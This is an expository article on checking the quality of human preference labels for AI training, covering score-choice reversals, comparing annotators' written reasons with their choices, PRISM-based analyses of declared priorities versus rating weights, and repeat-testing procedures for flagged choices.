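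The organisers then searched for stronger contradictions. They found 55 pairs, from 44 reviewers, in which a reviewer had scored one paper higher on all four features but ranked it lower. In another 349 cases, from 176 reviewers, the reviewer had ranked a paper they marked as fatally flawed above one without such a flaw. The organisers suggested that either the reviewers had been careless or the four features left out something the reviewers cared about. They could not tell which from the scores and rankings, so they recommended asking the reviewer.

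### Why close pairs produce most of the flags

An annotator can produce a reversal without making any slip. Suppose that their impression of a response varies from one reading to the next with a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale, and that they read both responses afresh before choosing. Ignoring rounding, the scores and the choice will conflict this often:

| True difference in quality | Chance of a reversal |
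| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 36% |
| 2 points | 14% |
| 3 points | 3% |

The Mechanical Turk data fit this pattern. The average score gap was 1.28 points in reversed pairs and 1.58 in pairs where both tasks gave the same winner. The workers who chose also disagreed with each other more on the reversed pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that AI judges' inconsistency and their disagreement with people both depend on how close the pair is.

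Reversals should be rare when one response is clearly worse, and recent tests of AI evaluators support this. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five AI evaluators on 403 pairs in which one response appropriately used what the system knew about the user and the other did not. When the evaluators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in about 1%. When they saw both responses and chose the better one, they were right 89.0% of the time. Choosing separated many pairs that had tied on scores, but it also produced more wrong answers.

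The size of the score gap therefore affects how likely a flagged choice is to be a slip. Say that annotators click the wrong response 5% of the time. If the scores differ by only one point, perhaps 30% of the choices they intend to make will go against the scores. The chance that a reversal is a slip is then

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.11.

With a four-point gap, perhaps 2% of intended choices will go against the scores, and the chance becomes

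(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.72.

The 30% and 2% are invented, but a project could estimate its own figures by asking annotators to confirm a sample of their choices. If it flagged every one-point reversal, it would mostly flag honest judgements about close pairs. Down-weighting those judgements would remove the fine distinctions that developers want to learn from choices.

### Asking for the same probability twice

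An annotator's stated judgments can also contradict one another, regardless of what the annotator chooses. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested for this with 60 workers who compared two image generators. One generator received each prompt as written, and the other received the same words in random order, so its images should have been worse. For four sets of images, the workers separately stated the chance that the first generator was better and the chance that the second was better.

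The two answers should add up to 100%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky allowed some room for error, but excluded anyone whose answers added up to more than 110% even once. They also removed people who were not native English speakers or had submitted the survey more than once, which left 29 of the 60 workers. The remaining workers favoured the expected generator more strongly, and it mattered less which of the two questions they were answering. The filter made the result clearer but didn't change it, since the unfiltered answers had already favoured the expected generator.

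Excluding people after one failure becomes harsher as they do more work. A conscientious worker whose answers total more than 110% on one comparison in ten has a 34% chance of exclusion after four comparisons and an 88% chance after twenty. A project with hundreds of comparisons per annotator should instead look at how often each person fails. It should also check for totals that are too low, since someone who answers 20% and 20% passes the original test. Someone who answers 50% every time without looking at the images also passes, so the test is better at finding people who misunderstand probability than people who are not trying.

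### What to flag

A choice should be flagged as a mismatch when the same annotator scored the rejected response clearly higher. On a seven-point scale, a gap of two points is a reasonable starting threshold. Reversed pairs in the Mechanical Turk data had an average gap of 1.28, so if the pooled scores were whole numbers, at most 28% of those pairs had a gap of two or more. Requiring two points would have reduced the conflicts from 59.4% of all pairs to at most 4%.

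On a 100-point scale, the threshold should be well above 15, given how much PRISM annotators vary. A better method is to have annotators rescore some responses without seeing their earlier scores, then set the threshold above the differences between the two sets of scores. If annotators score several qualities, the project can use the conference organisers' test and flag a choice when the rejected response scored higher on every quality.

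A firm choice between two responses with equal scores doesn't need a flag. A declared tie with unequal scores rarely needs one either, because the usual training loss doesn't use ties and developers leave them out. Among choices that contradict the scores, those marked "much better" are the most urgent to check, since a slight preference is easier to reconcile with a contrary score. The annotator should see both responses again before anyone changes the label, because the mistake may be in the scores.

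## Comparing written reasons with choices

An annotator's scores show which response they rated higher, but not what they noticed about it. Written reasons add that detail. If the reason fits the rejected response, as in the "Jacob Zuma" example, the annotator may have clicked the wrong one.

### Predicting the choice from the reason

A second reader, either a person or a language model, receives the prompt, both responses and the annotator's reason, but not the recorded choice. The reader predicts which response the annotator chose, and a wrong prediction raises a mismatch flag. Hiding the choice is important because a reader who knows it can interpret almost any vague reason as support for it.

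In a sample comparison that Wang and colleagues gave to the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators, the prompt asked for four actions that increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One response followed these instructions and suggested planting trees, while the other used capital letters and suggested exercise, which uses up oxygen. The writer of the sample reason criticises the capital letters and the incorrect facts about respiration, so a reader can tell that the writer preferred the list with lower-case letters. If the recorded choice were the other list, a check that compares reasons with choices would flag it.

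Most real reasons reveal which response the annotator chose. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 92.4% contain a verdict such as "Response 1 is better", which the project has to hide from the reader. Nearly half of the sentences containing a verdict continue with "because" and part of the explanation, so it is better to delete only the verdict than the whole sentence. The response numbers should also be replaced with randomly assigned letters, so that the reader has to match each description to a response. Before deleting the verdict, software can compare it with the recorded choice to find annotators who wrote that Response 1 was better but clicked Response 2.

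A language model may also ignore the annotator's written reason and predict the response it prefers itself. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 74.8% of maths comparisons but only 55.6% of creative-writing ones. A model that relied on GPT-4o's preferences would flag about 44% of the creative-writing choices, whatever reasons the annotators had given.

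To separate the effect of the reason from what the model would predict anyway, a team can have the model predict the annotator's choice twice, once without the reason and once with it. Suppose the annotator chose A. Without the reason, the model gives A an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. With the reason, the chance falls to 30%, or odds of 0.43 to 1. The reason cuts the odds by a factor of 9.3, which is good evidence that it conflicts with the choice. In another case, the reason raises the chance of A from 10% to 15%. The model still predicts B, so the basic procedure would flag the choice even though the reason slightly supports it.

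Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, use a measure of the same effect across a whole dataset. If Z is the choice, R the reason and S the prompt with its two responses, the measure is the conditional mutual information

I(Z; R | S) = average of log [P(Z | R, S) / P(Z | S)].

If written reasons add almost no information about the choices beyond what the prompts and responses provide, comparing the reasons with the choices cannot help to find errors. To test whether the reader that predicts the choices is using the reasons, a project can swap the reasons between comparisons. If the predictions stay just as accurate, the reader is not using the reasons.

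Readers also make mistakes. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for a related task, deciding which of two responses better expressed a given set of values. They ran every pair in both orders because AI judges can favour a response because of its position. The model still got between 9% and 20% of hand-labelled pairs wrong, depending on the language and the values. A reader with a similar error rate would flag many sound choices. It should be able to answer "cannot tell", and a project should flag a choice only when the reader makes the same confident prediction in both orders.

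### What else a reason can reveal

A reason can match the choice and still be wrong. Another sample comparison for HelpSteer2-Preference is about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The responses give 8pm and 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Suppose an annotator picks 10pm and explains that Singapore is nine hours ahead. The reader would predict this choice correctly and not flag it, so someone has to check factual claims separately.

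Sometimes a reason fits neither response. An annotator might praise a table when neither response has one, perhaps because they confused two tasks or pasted in an old explanation. A reader who has to pick a response anyway will match the recorded choice about half the time by chance, and the problem will then go unnoticed. Readers should therefore be able to answer "fits neither", and that answer should be recorded separately.

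Software can find copied reasons by comparing each one with the annotator's earlier reasons and with other annotators' reasons. Short phrases such as "clearer and more detailed" can recur without copying, so a long identical passage is better evidence. The comparison should exclude any wording that the instructions require, because it would make independently written reasons look copied.

Reasons written by an AI model are a more serious problem, because a model can argue for either response. Ye and colleagues told a model which of two answers was better, once correctly and once incorrectly, and asked each time for a judgement to match. An annotator who clicked at random and then asked a chatbot to justify the click would pass the prediction test nearly every time. A reason that matches the choice is therefore evidence of care only if the annotator wrote it.

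A reason may also conflict with the recorded strength of a preference. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines allow "slightly better" only when the responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. An annotator who chose that option and then described a serious factual error in the other response has probably recorded the wrong strength. This check depends on the project's rules. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to rely on their own opinions, so "I liked its tone" was a valid reason to choose a response, even if it contained a mistake.

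### How projects have checked and used reasons

Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators chose the best of four responses, and had to explain every choice in their first ten tasks, which were for training. Some of these training tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, and the other three responses would be about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave.

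Reviewers also read a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations and graded the reasons as high, medium or low quality. Annotators worked in groups of about 500, each from a single country. A group could start the main phase only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests and earning a medium or high grade on at least 85% of its audited reasons.

In the main phase, the project asked for reasons on 28% of annotations and audited them in a similar way. It removed annotators who repeatedly gave low-quality reasons, copied text or appeared to be using AI tools. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple quality or performance checks. That total covers every kind of check, so it does not show how many were identified through their reasons alone.

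The audit graded how well annotators explained their choices, and reviewers did not try to predict the choices from the explanations. A thoughtful, specific explanation could therefore earn a high grade even if it described a response the annotator had rejected. Language would complicate a prediction test on this dataset, because annotators had to write their reasons in English for the reviewers, although 66% of the comparisons are in other languages. Some apparent conflicts between reasons and choices would come from awkward English rather than careless choices.

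The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had more freedom, and their reasons average about four sentences. Wang and colleagues split each reason into a verdict and an explanation, deleted verdicts that annotators repeated at the end, and discarded the 7.6% of reasons that had no verdict. They considered having a language model rewrite these instead, but decided the risk of it inventing or contradicting something was too high.

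Some of the discarded reasons described each response without comparing them. In others, the annotator wrote that the two were equally good, which the form didn't let them record. Discarding these reasons made sense for a team that wanted uniform training text, but the ones describing a tie are some of the most useful in the dataset for finding noise. An annotator who picks one response and then calls the two equally good probably had little or no preference.

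Wang and colleagues also used a language model to identify the considerations in each remaining reason. Annotators mentioned helpfulness in 77.5% of these reasons, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, length in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. The researchers then checked for 24 other factors. In 90.1% of reasons, annotators mentioned at least one factor close to the official criteria, such as relevance or truthfulness. They mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, in only 5.9%, and sycophancy, meaning the response matched the user's beliefs or way of writing, in 1.4%.

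Wang and colleagues took the low figures for style and sycophancy as a sign that their guidance had worked. It may have, but it also told annotators which considerations were supposed to count. An annotator won over by a friendly tone would have known to cite correctness instead, or could have come up with that reason after choosing. The percentages are good evidence of what annotators thought they should write, but weaker evidence of what influenced them.

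Simple word counts are even less reliable. The original analysis found words related to correctness in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same word list to the HelpSteer2 reasons and reported 67.7%, without explaining the difference.

HelpSteer3-Preference is larger, with more than 40,000 comparisons, and had stricter rules for reasons. Annotators had to write between 10 and 50 words, start with the verdict, avoid vague statements and use no AI-generated text. Starting with the verdict gives annotators a chance to notice that they clicked the wrong response, and it makes the verdict easy to check with software. But shorter reasons give a reader less information. They average 215 characters, compared with 483 in the earlier dataset, and only 144 in the non-English part of HelpSteer3-Preference.

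The HelpSteer3 guidelines also asked annotators to explain each response's helpfulness score separately, in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response. These explanations would suit a prediction test well. The project could remove each explanation's opening sentence, in which annotators had to state how helpful the response was, and a reader could then judge from the rest which response the annotator thought better. Wang and colleagues did not use the annotators' reasons for their choices in this way. They counted keywords in the reasons and trained their reward models on the scores and rankings.

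### Training on the reasons themselves

HelpSteer2 trained a model to write an explanation like an annotator's and then name the better response. This model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better response in each of 2,985 pairs. The best HelpSteer2 model trained on preference scores got 94.1, but it had also learned from the helpfulness scores, so the gap is not due to the reasons alone.

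A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same set-up but learned only to name the better response. It scored 90.0, about two points higher than the model that also learned to explain its choice. Most of the difference came from maths and coding, where training on explanations lowered the score from 90.9 to 84.9. On difficult general conversations, which most resemble the training data, it raised the score from 80.0 to 82.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can infer the reasons for a preference by itself more effectively than it can learn them from people's explanations. They add that a larger dataset or more structured explanations might give a different result.

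More recent models do benefit from explanations they write themselves. HelpSteer3-Preference describes models trained to write a critique before scoring a response, with rewards for matching the human scores and rankings. The best of these got 84.2% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, while the best Bradley–Terry model got 82.4%. The two started from different language models, which may account for some of the difference. Writing the critiques also takes more than 100 times as much computing power per judgement.

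Ye and colleagues used a related method in 2024. They had a model write several judgements of each pair and counted those that agreed with the human label as correct. The method assumes the label is right instead of using the reasons to question it, so a wrong label trains the model to argue for the worse answer.

Just and colleagues added machine-written reasons to DPO training. On one dataset, training on 3,000 examples with reasons reached the same win rate as training on 9,000 without them. But a model trained on shuffled reasons, none of which matched its comparison, lost 99% of contests against one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons rewritten to mean the opposite lost 87% and won 10%. A developer who plans to train on annotators' reasons should therefore first remove any that fit neither response. The machine-written reasons could not have exposed wrong labels,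 though, because the model that wrote them was given the labels.

All of these experiments test how useful written reasons are for training models. A reason that is too brief or clumsy to help train a model may still show that the annotator clicked the wrong button.

### How many flagged choices are wrong

Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong, and that reasons conflict with 60% of the wrong choices and 10% of the right ones. All three figures are assumptions. Out of 1,000 labels, the results would be:

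| | Wrong choices | Right choices | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason conflicts | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reason does not conflict | 80 | 720 | 800 |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged choice is wrong is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.60.

Dropping every flagged pair would remove 20% of the data and cut the error rate from 20% to 10%. It would also throw away 80 correct labels. If the project has time to recheck 200 labels, checking the flagged ones would find 120 errors, compared with about 40 in a random sample.

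The result depends heavily on how common errors are. If 5% of labels were wrong and the other two assumptions stayed the same, only 24% of flagged choices would be errors. A team that dropped every flagged pair would then discard about three good labels for each bad one.

The assumption that reasons conflict with 60% of wrong choices is also more optimistic than it looks. People who click the wrong button usually write a reason for the response they meant to choose, so perhaps 90% of these slips would produce a conflict. People who sincerely prefer the worse response write reasons that match their choice, so their conflict rate may be no higher than the 10% for right choices. At those rates, slips would have to make up 62.5% of all errors for 60% of wrong choices to produce a conflict. If slips made up only 25% of errors, 30% of wrong choices would produce a conflict, and a flagged choice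 would have a 43% chance of being wrong. Dropping the flagged pairs would then lower the error rate only from 20% to about 16%.

Projects can only check labels that come with reasons. If annotators explained 28% of their choices, as in the main phase of Community Alignment, checking those labels would lower the error rate for the whole dataset from 20% to 17.6% under the original assumptions. Asking for more reasons would help, but writing a reason takes much longer than clicking a choice, and annotators in a hurry may write worse ones.

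The published accounts of Community Alignment and the two HelpSteer datasets don't report a measured precision for such flags, which is the share of flagged choices that are wrong. A project could measure precision by planting errors in comparisons on which several careful annotators agree. It would reverse some of the recorded choices, leave the written reasons unchanged, and count how many reversed and how many unreversed choices the reader flags. The proportion of reversed choices should match the project's best estimate of its real error rate, because precision depends on that rate.

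Planted errors imitate slips, so they would not show how well the method finds sincere mistakes. Attention tests provide real wrong choices and the reasons people gave for them, but someone who fails one, for example by choosing a recipe over a science essay, was probably not reading at all. Maths problems and factual questions with known answers are a better source of sincere mistakes, though the method may work differently on questions of taste.

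## Comparing declared priorities with the weights behind a person's ratings

An annotator's scores, choices and reasons can all share the same bias, such as a preference for long answers. Project staff can look for such a bias by asking the annotator what matters in a response and estimating from their ratings what they actually reward. A large gap between the two suggests that the ratings need a closer look.

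This comparison is policy capturing applied to chatbot responses. It requires data from people who have both declared their priorities and rated many responses. PRISM is the largest public dataset that has been used this way.

### What PRISM recorded

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the crowdworking site Prolific in late 2023. Each person first filled in a survey, using sliders from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Other statements covered fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the person's own values.

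Kirk and colleagues then asked each annotator for six conversations: two on any subject, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening prompt. The annotator rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. Afterwards the annotator judged how well that model's first answer had done on each attribute and how much each attribute had mattered to the choice, then wrote open feedback. Nobody told annotators what a good response was. The researchers told the models to keep answers within 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

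The reasons people gave after a conversation correlated only weakly with the priorities they had declared in the survey. Both are self-reports, so the weak correlation does not show which qualities they rated more highly.

### Estimating the weights

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, modelled the rating s that annotator i gave response j in conversation c as

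s_icj = α_c + Σ_k β_k x_cjk + μ_m(j) + π_p(j) + ε_icj.

Each x is a feature of the response, such as its length, and β is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. The terms μ and π account for the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen, and ε is the residual.

The constant α_c, called a conversation fixed effect, accounts for everything that the responses to one prompt have in common. Suppose an annotator rates four answers about recipes at 90, 80, 70 and 60, and four about abortion at 50, 40, 30 and 20. The regression uses only the differences within each set of four, not the 40-point drop between the topics.

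To bring in declared priorities, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with what the annotator had said:

weight of annotator i on feature k = β_k + γ_k S_ik.

S_ik is the importance the annotator gave attribute k minus their average for all seven attributes, divided by the standard deviation of their seven answers. If someone's answers average 85 with a standard deviation of 7, and they give factuality 95, their S for factuality is 1.4. With a β of 4 and a γ of 1, that person's weight is 5.4 points, compared with 4 for someone whose answer for factuality equals their own average. Relative importance is more informative than the raw slider value here because people call nearly everything important, with helpfulness, factuality and fluency all averaging between 86 and 90.

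A positive γ means that people who declare an attribute a priority also tend to reward it in their ratings. Because γ describes annotators as a group, flagging an individual annotator requires a separate set of weights for that person, which takes far more data.

### Length had the largest weight

The analysis covers 29,347 responses to opening prompts, which 1,396 annotators rated in 7,978 conversations. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response. Seven were rough text measures of the attributes in the survey. The measure for factuality, for example, counts numbers and capitalised words, and the one for safety counts phrases such as "be careful". The other five features had not come up in the survey at all. The main weights were:

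| Feature | In the survey? | Rating points per standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | No | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as fluency | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Yes, as safety | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight even though the models had been told to be brief. An answer of about 50 words can easily be too short, and a longer one may contain something useful, so the weight is not a measure of bias. It also does not contradict the annotators' declared priorities, because the survey did not let them say how much length mattered. A list of sensible-sounding attributes can therefore leave out the feature most strongly linked to people's ratings.

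The features, the model and the screen position together explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations. The remaining variation may have causes other than carelessness.

### The gap depends on how the attribute is measured

Declared priorities did not predict the weights on the text measures. The average γ across the seven attributes was 0.09 points (standard error 0.08, p = 0.30). Even the top of the 95% interval, 0.25, is far smaller than the weight on length.

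The text measures were too poor to show that people don't know what they want from a chatbot. None of them tests whether a statement is true, so an annotator who prefers a short correct answer to a wrong one full of dates would appear to care little about factuality. Chen and colleagues compared each measure with annotators' own judgements of the answer they had rated highest. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relationship with how factual people found that answer (a standardised coefficient of 0.01), while length had a stronger one (0.09).

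Chen and colleagues therefore tried two other ways to measure the attributes. One combined all twelve features, giving more weight to those that predicted how people perceived an attribute. The other used what other annotators thought of the model that wrote the response, not the text of the response itself. If those annotators found a model's answers factual, every answer from that model counted as high on factuality. The researchers built both measures from a random half of the annotators and tested them on the other half.

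| How the attribute was measured | Average γ, tested separately | Average γ, tested together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text measure | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Twelve features combined | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other annotators' view of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

(The 0.08 differs slightly from the earlier 0.09 because this regression has extra controls.)

Annotators who put factuality first gave higher ratings to models that other people found factual. This link was specific to the declared priority, since the average γ fell to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with other people's views of a different attribute.

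Some of the advantage may come from averaging, since many people's opinions of a model are less noisy than a word count for one response. There were also only 21 models, and those that did well on one attribute generally did well on the rest. After Chen and colleagues removed this general quality, γ fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. The measure gives every response from a model the same value, so it can't help check a single choice.

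All three tests used the same people and ratings, but the gap between priorities and ratings was large with some measures and small with others. Before calling an annotator inconsistent, a project has to show that its measure of factuality, for example, matches what annotators perceive as factual.

### Asking about something concrete

Annotators had no slider for length, but some mentioned it in their written feedback. Chen and colleagues used search rules to detect these comments, and found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of annotators and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

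Annotators who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and the result held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. In the main estimate, an annotator who asked for shorter answers in all of their other conversations would give length 6.16 points less weight than one who asked in none, which would roughly cancel the average weight of 5.56. This is an extrapolation, because requests were rare and the rules missed about four in five of them. Relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the weight on length when included in the same regression.

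Oddly, making a request had no detectable relationship with the weight on length in the same conversation. People may be complaining about the later turns, or one set of four ratings may be too small to show the effect.

A direct question such as "Do you prefer shorter answers?" therefore looks more promising than a slider for helpfulness, although PRISM did not ask one. The reasons annotators gave for particular choices would be a poor substitute, because they closely followed how well people thought the response had done on the named attribute and had almost no relationship with the response's measured features. For example, someone who likes a long answer may honestly report that it seemed more informative.

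### Six conversations are too few to judge a person

Annotators seem to differ in what they reward. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length has a standard deviation of 4.4 rating points across people, so one annotator might give length a weight of 1 and another a weight of 10. Working out the weight for a particular annotator is difficult.

Chen and colleagues split each annotator's conversations (a median of six) into two random halves and estimated the person's weights separately in each. The two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.021 across the twelve features.

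The annotators may not have been rating at random, because with so few ratings, even a sincere annotator with firm preferences would produce weights that looked like noise. Chen and colleagues simulated annotators with stable differences of the size they had estimated, gave them the same number of conversations as the real ones, and got correlations of only 0.006 to 0.044. Doubling the differences raised the correlation to 0.133 at most.

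A project could take annotators who all say relevance matters most to them and flag the tenth whose ratings give it the least weight. If it repeated this with new conversations, and the two sets of estimated weights followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.021, it would flag about 10.6% of the same people again, compared with 10% if it chose people at random.

### Declared priorities add little to predictions

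If people's declared priorities reflect how they rate, they should help predict those ratings. Chen and colleagues first fitted a model to everyone's ratings, and it correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs in held-out conversations. Adding the survey sliders in various ways changed this by between −0.23 and 0.02 percentage points. The most useful personal information, which included written requests about length and formatting, added 0.13 points. A better model of the average annotator, which used no personal information, added 1.11 points.

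In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) found much the same with fiction and poetry. They surveyed 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for, then had each choose between 100 pairs of short passages. The survey answers were of limited use for predicting the choices. This may again be partly a measurement problem, because a reader who wants a gripping plot will struggle to find one in a 150-word extract.

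A model trained on 90 of a reader's own choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. Both figures are probably too high, because each test had at most ten pairs and Chung and colleagues kept whichever of ten rounds of training scored best on the test itself. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a project could learn someone's taste quickly. A model that guessed at random would average about 74% on the best of ten independent attempts. Successive rounds are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still account for much of the apparent success.

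Priorities might also fail to match ratings because people change their minds. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM annotators two years later and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though people may find it easy to agree with their own words. When given the chance, 47% edited the text, but most of the edits were small.

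The returning annotators also tried four chatbots without knowing which was which. After seeing one answer from each, they picked the chatbot trained on their own ratings 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, an ordinary model 22.0%, and a model given a written profile of them 17.7%. The model with the profile may have been picked least because it wrote the shortest answers, rather than because the profile was inaccurate. Every extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being picked by 1.57. Some of the profiles also contained only demographic details, so the experiment is not a clean test of declared priorities.

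### Consistent people can have the largest gaps

More choices and simpler features should make the test more reliable, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used both. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, making 60 choices per session for up to five sessions. They saw eight facts about each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add and the time spent waiting. For most pairs, software drew each fact independently at random, which makes it easy to estimate each fact's weight separately.

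The 132 people who finished all five sessions then scored how much each of the eight facts had influenced their decisions, from −3 to 3, and ranked all eight. They could also describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with the importance of each fact in a model fitted to the person's choices.

Keswani and colleagues were surprised to find that the gap between scored and inferred importance was largest among people who answered most consistently when shown the same pair of patients again. They attribute this to these people relying on very few facts but reporting that several others had mattered too. Judges in the older policy-capturing studies did the same.

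The evidence for this pattern is weak. Keswani and colleagues divided people into four groups by how stable their answers and fitted models were, then tested whether the gap between declared priorities and the weights behind ratings differed between groups. The test statistic was 7.69 with three degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.053). The p-value was 0.65 with ranks in place of scores and 0.25 with written strategies.

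The scoring scale may have produced some of the gap by itself. Suppose a person decides almost entirely on years of life gained, and their fitted model gives that fact 80% of the total importance. They score it 3, the maximum, and give each of the other seven facts a 1 because it occasionally broke a tie. Years of life gained then gets 3 of their 10 points, or 30%. They can't express a stronger emphasis unless they give the minor facts a zero. Someone who weighs all eight facts about equally can report this accurately and will show almost no gap.

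If the pattern is real, a project that distrusted the annotators with the largest gaps would partly penalise people for consistently following a simple rule.

### A test that could work for one person

A project can avoid most of these problems by testing one concrete feature at a time. For example, if annotators say that length hardly matters to them, the project could mix into their normal work pairs in which one response has the same content as the other but in more words. The share of these pairs in which an annotator picks the longer response directly measures how much they favour length, so no regression is necessary.

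The test needs enough pairs to avoid flagging people by chance. An annotator who is indifferent to length will pick the padded response in at least five of six pairs 11% of the time, so the test would wrongly flag about 55 of 500 such annotators. Requiring 30 out of 40 lowers the chance to about 0.1%, or less than one annotator in 500. Forty extra comparisons per person is expensive, so a project would probably do this only for a feature it already suspects, such as length or formatting.

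When an annotator's ratings show a preference they did not declare, that preference may still be sincere. They might like fuller explanations without thinking of that as caring about length. Before discounting their ratings, the project should show them a few of the response pairs and ask which version they would want the model to write.

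## Telling mistakes from weak opinions and real disagreement

A mismatch flag can have several causes. Someone who scored response B higher but chose A may have made a mistake in either answer, may have no view about the pair, or may prefer A for a reason the scores don't cover. The project team can't tell which from the original answers, so they have to ask again.

### A procedure for flagged choices

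The first step is to repeat the comparison without showing the annotator their earlier answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items in between, and preferably repeating the comparison in a different session, so that annotators don't answer from memory.

One repeat is weak evidence, since someone with no preference will pick the same response half the time. Suppose 40% of flagged choices of A are slips by people who prefer B, 30% come from people with no preference, and 30% come from people who prefer A, and that anyone with a preference records it correctly 95% of the time. The chance that the original choice was a slip rises from 40% to 70% if the annotator picks B on a single repeat, and to 90% if they pick B on each of three repeats. The starting shares are invented, but a project could estimate its own from a sample of repeats.

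Next, the project should reword the question without changing its meaning. "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would not work, because it adds a second criterion. The project should then swap the order of the responses to catch annotators who habitually pick the first one. Finally, several other people should judge the pair without seeing the first person's answer.

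| What happens | Likely explanation | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The annotator picks the other response on every repeat | Slip | Correct the label |
| The answer varies from one repeat to the next | No settled opinion | Down-weight it or record a tie |
| The answer holds on repeats but changes with the wording or order | The form is shaping the answer | Fix the form and trust the label less |
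| The answer holds throughout, and others disagree | Different taste, or a different reading of the task | Ask why, and keep sincere preferences |
| The answer holds throughout, and others agree | The score or reason was probably wrong | Keep the label |

Some unflagged pairs should go through the same steps, to show how often annotators change their answers even when nothing was flagged. Without these pairs, annotators may learn that a repeated item means they made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator before judging their consistency.

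Repeating a question can't detect an annotator who consistently interprets it differently from others. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may repeat their own answers perfectly. Annotators can also differ in what they assume about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the car to drive badly has good reason to prefer the long one. In the paper's experiment, changing what human participants believed about the agent's abilities changed their preferences.

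### Forty-four repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes. For constructed preferences, which people form while answering, they recommend better questions and cautious interpretation. They call confused or careless answers measurement artefacts and would respond by fixing the form or screening annotators. They would keep genuine preferences in the training data, including those that other people don't share.

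To try out these categories, they searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four were measurement artefacts, and the last was a genuine but unsettled view about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

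The 57% figure does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the search kept only large differences and so left out everyone who gave a repeated response similar scores. Three of the 44 pairs also come from the three scores for the greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories by judgement, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern was likely because the content had helped to decide the category, though they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

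The greeting may have another explanation. PRISM annotators scored answers side by side, so a plain "Hi there!" might earn 100 beside a rude reply and 10 beside a warmer one. Someone who used the slider this way could still have a stable preference. Asking them several times to choose between the same two greetings would test this better.

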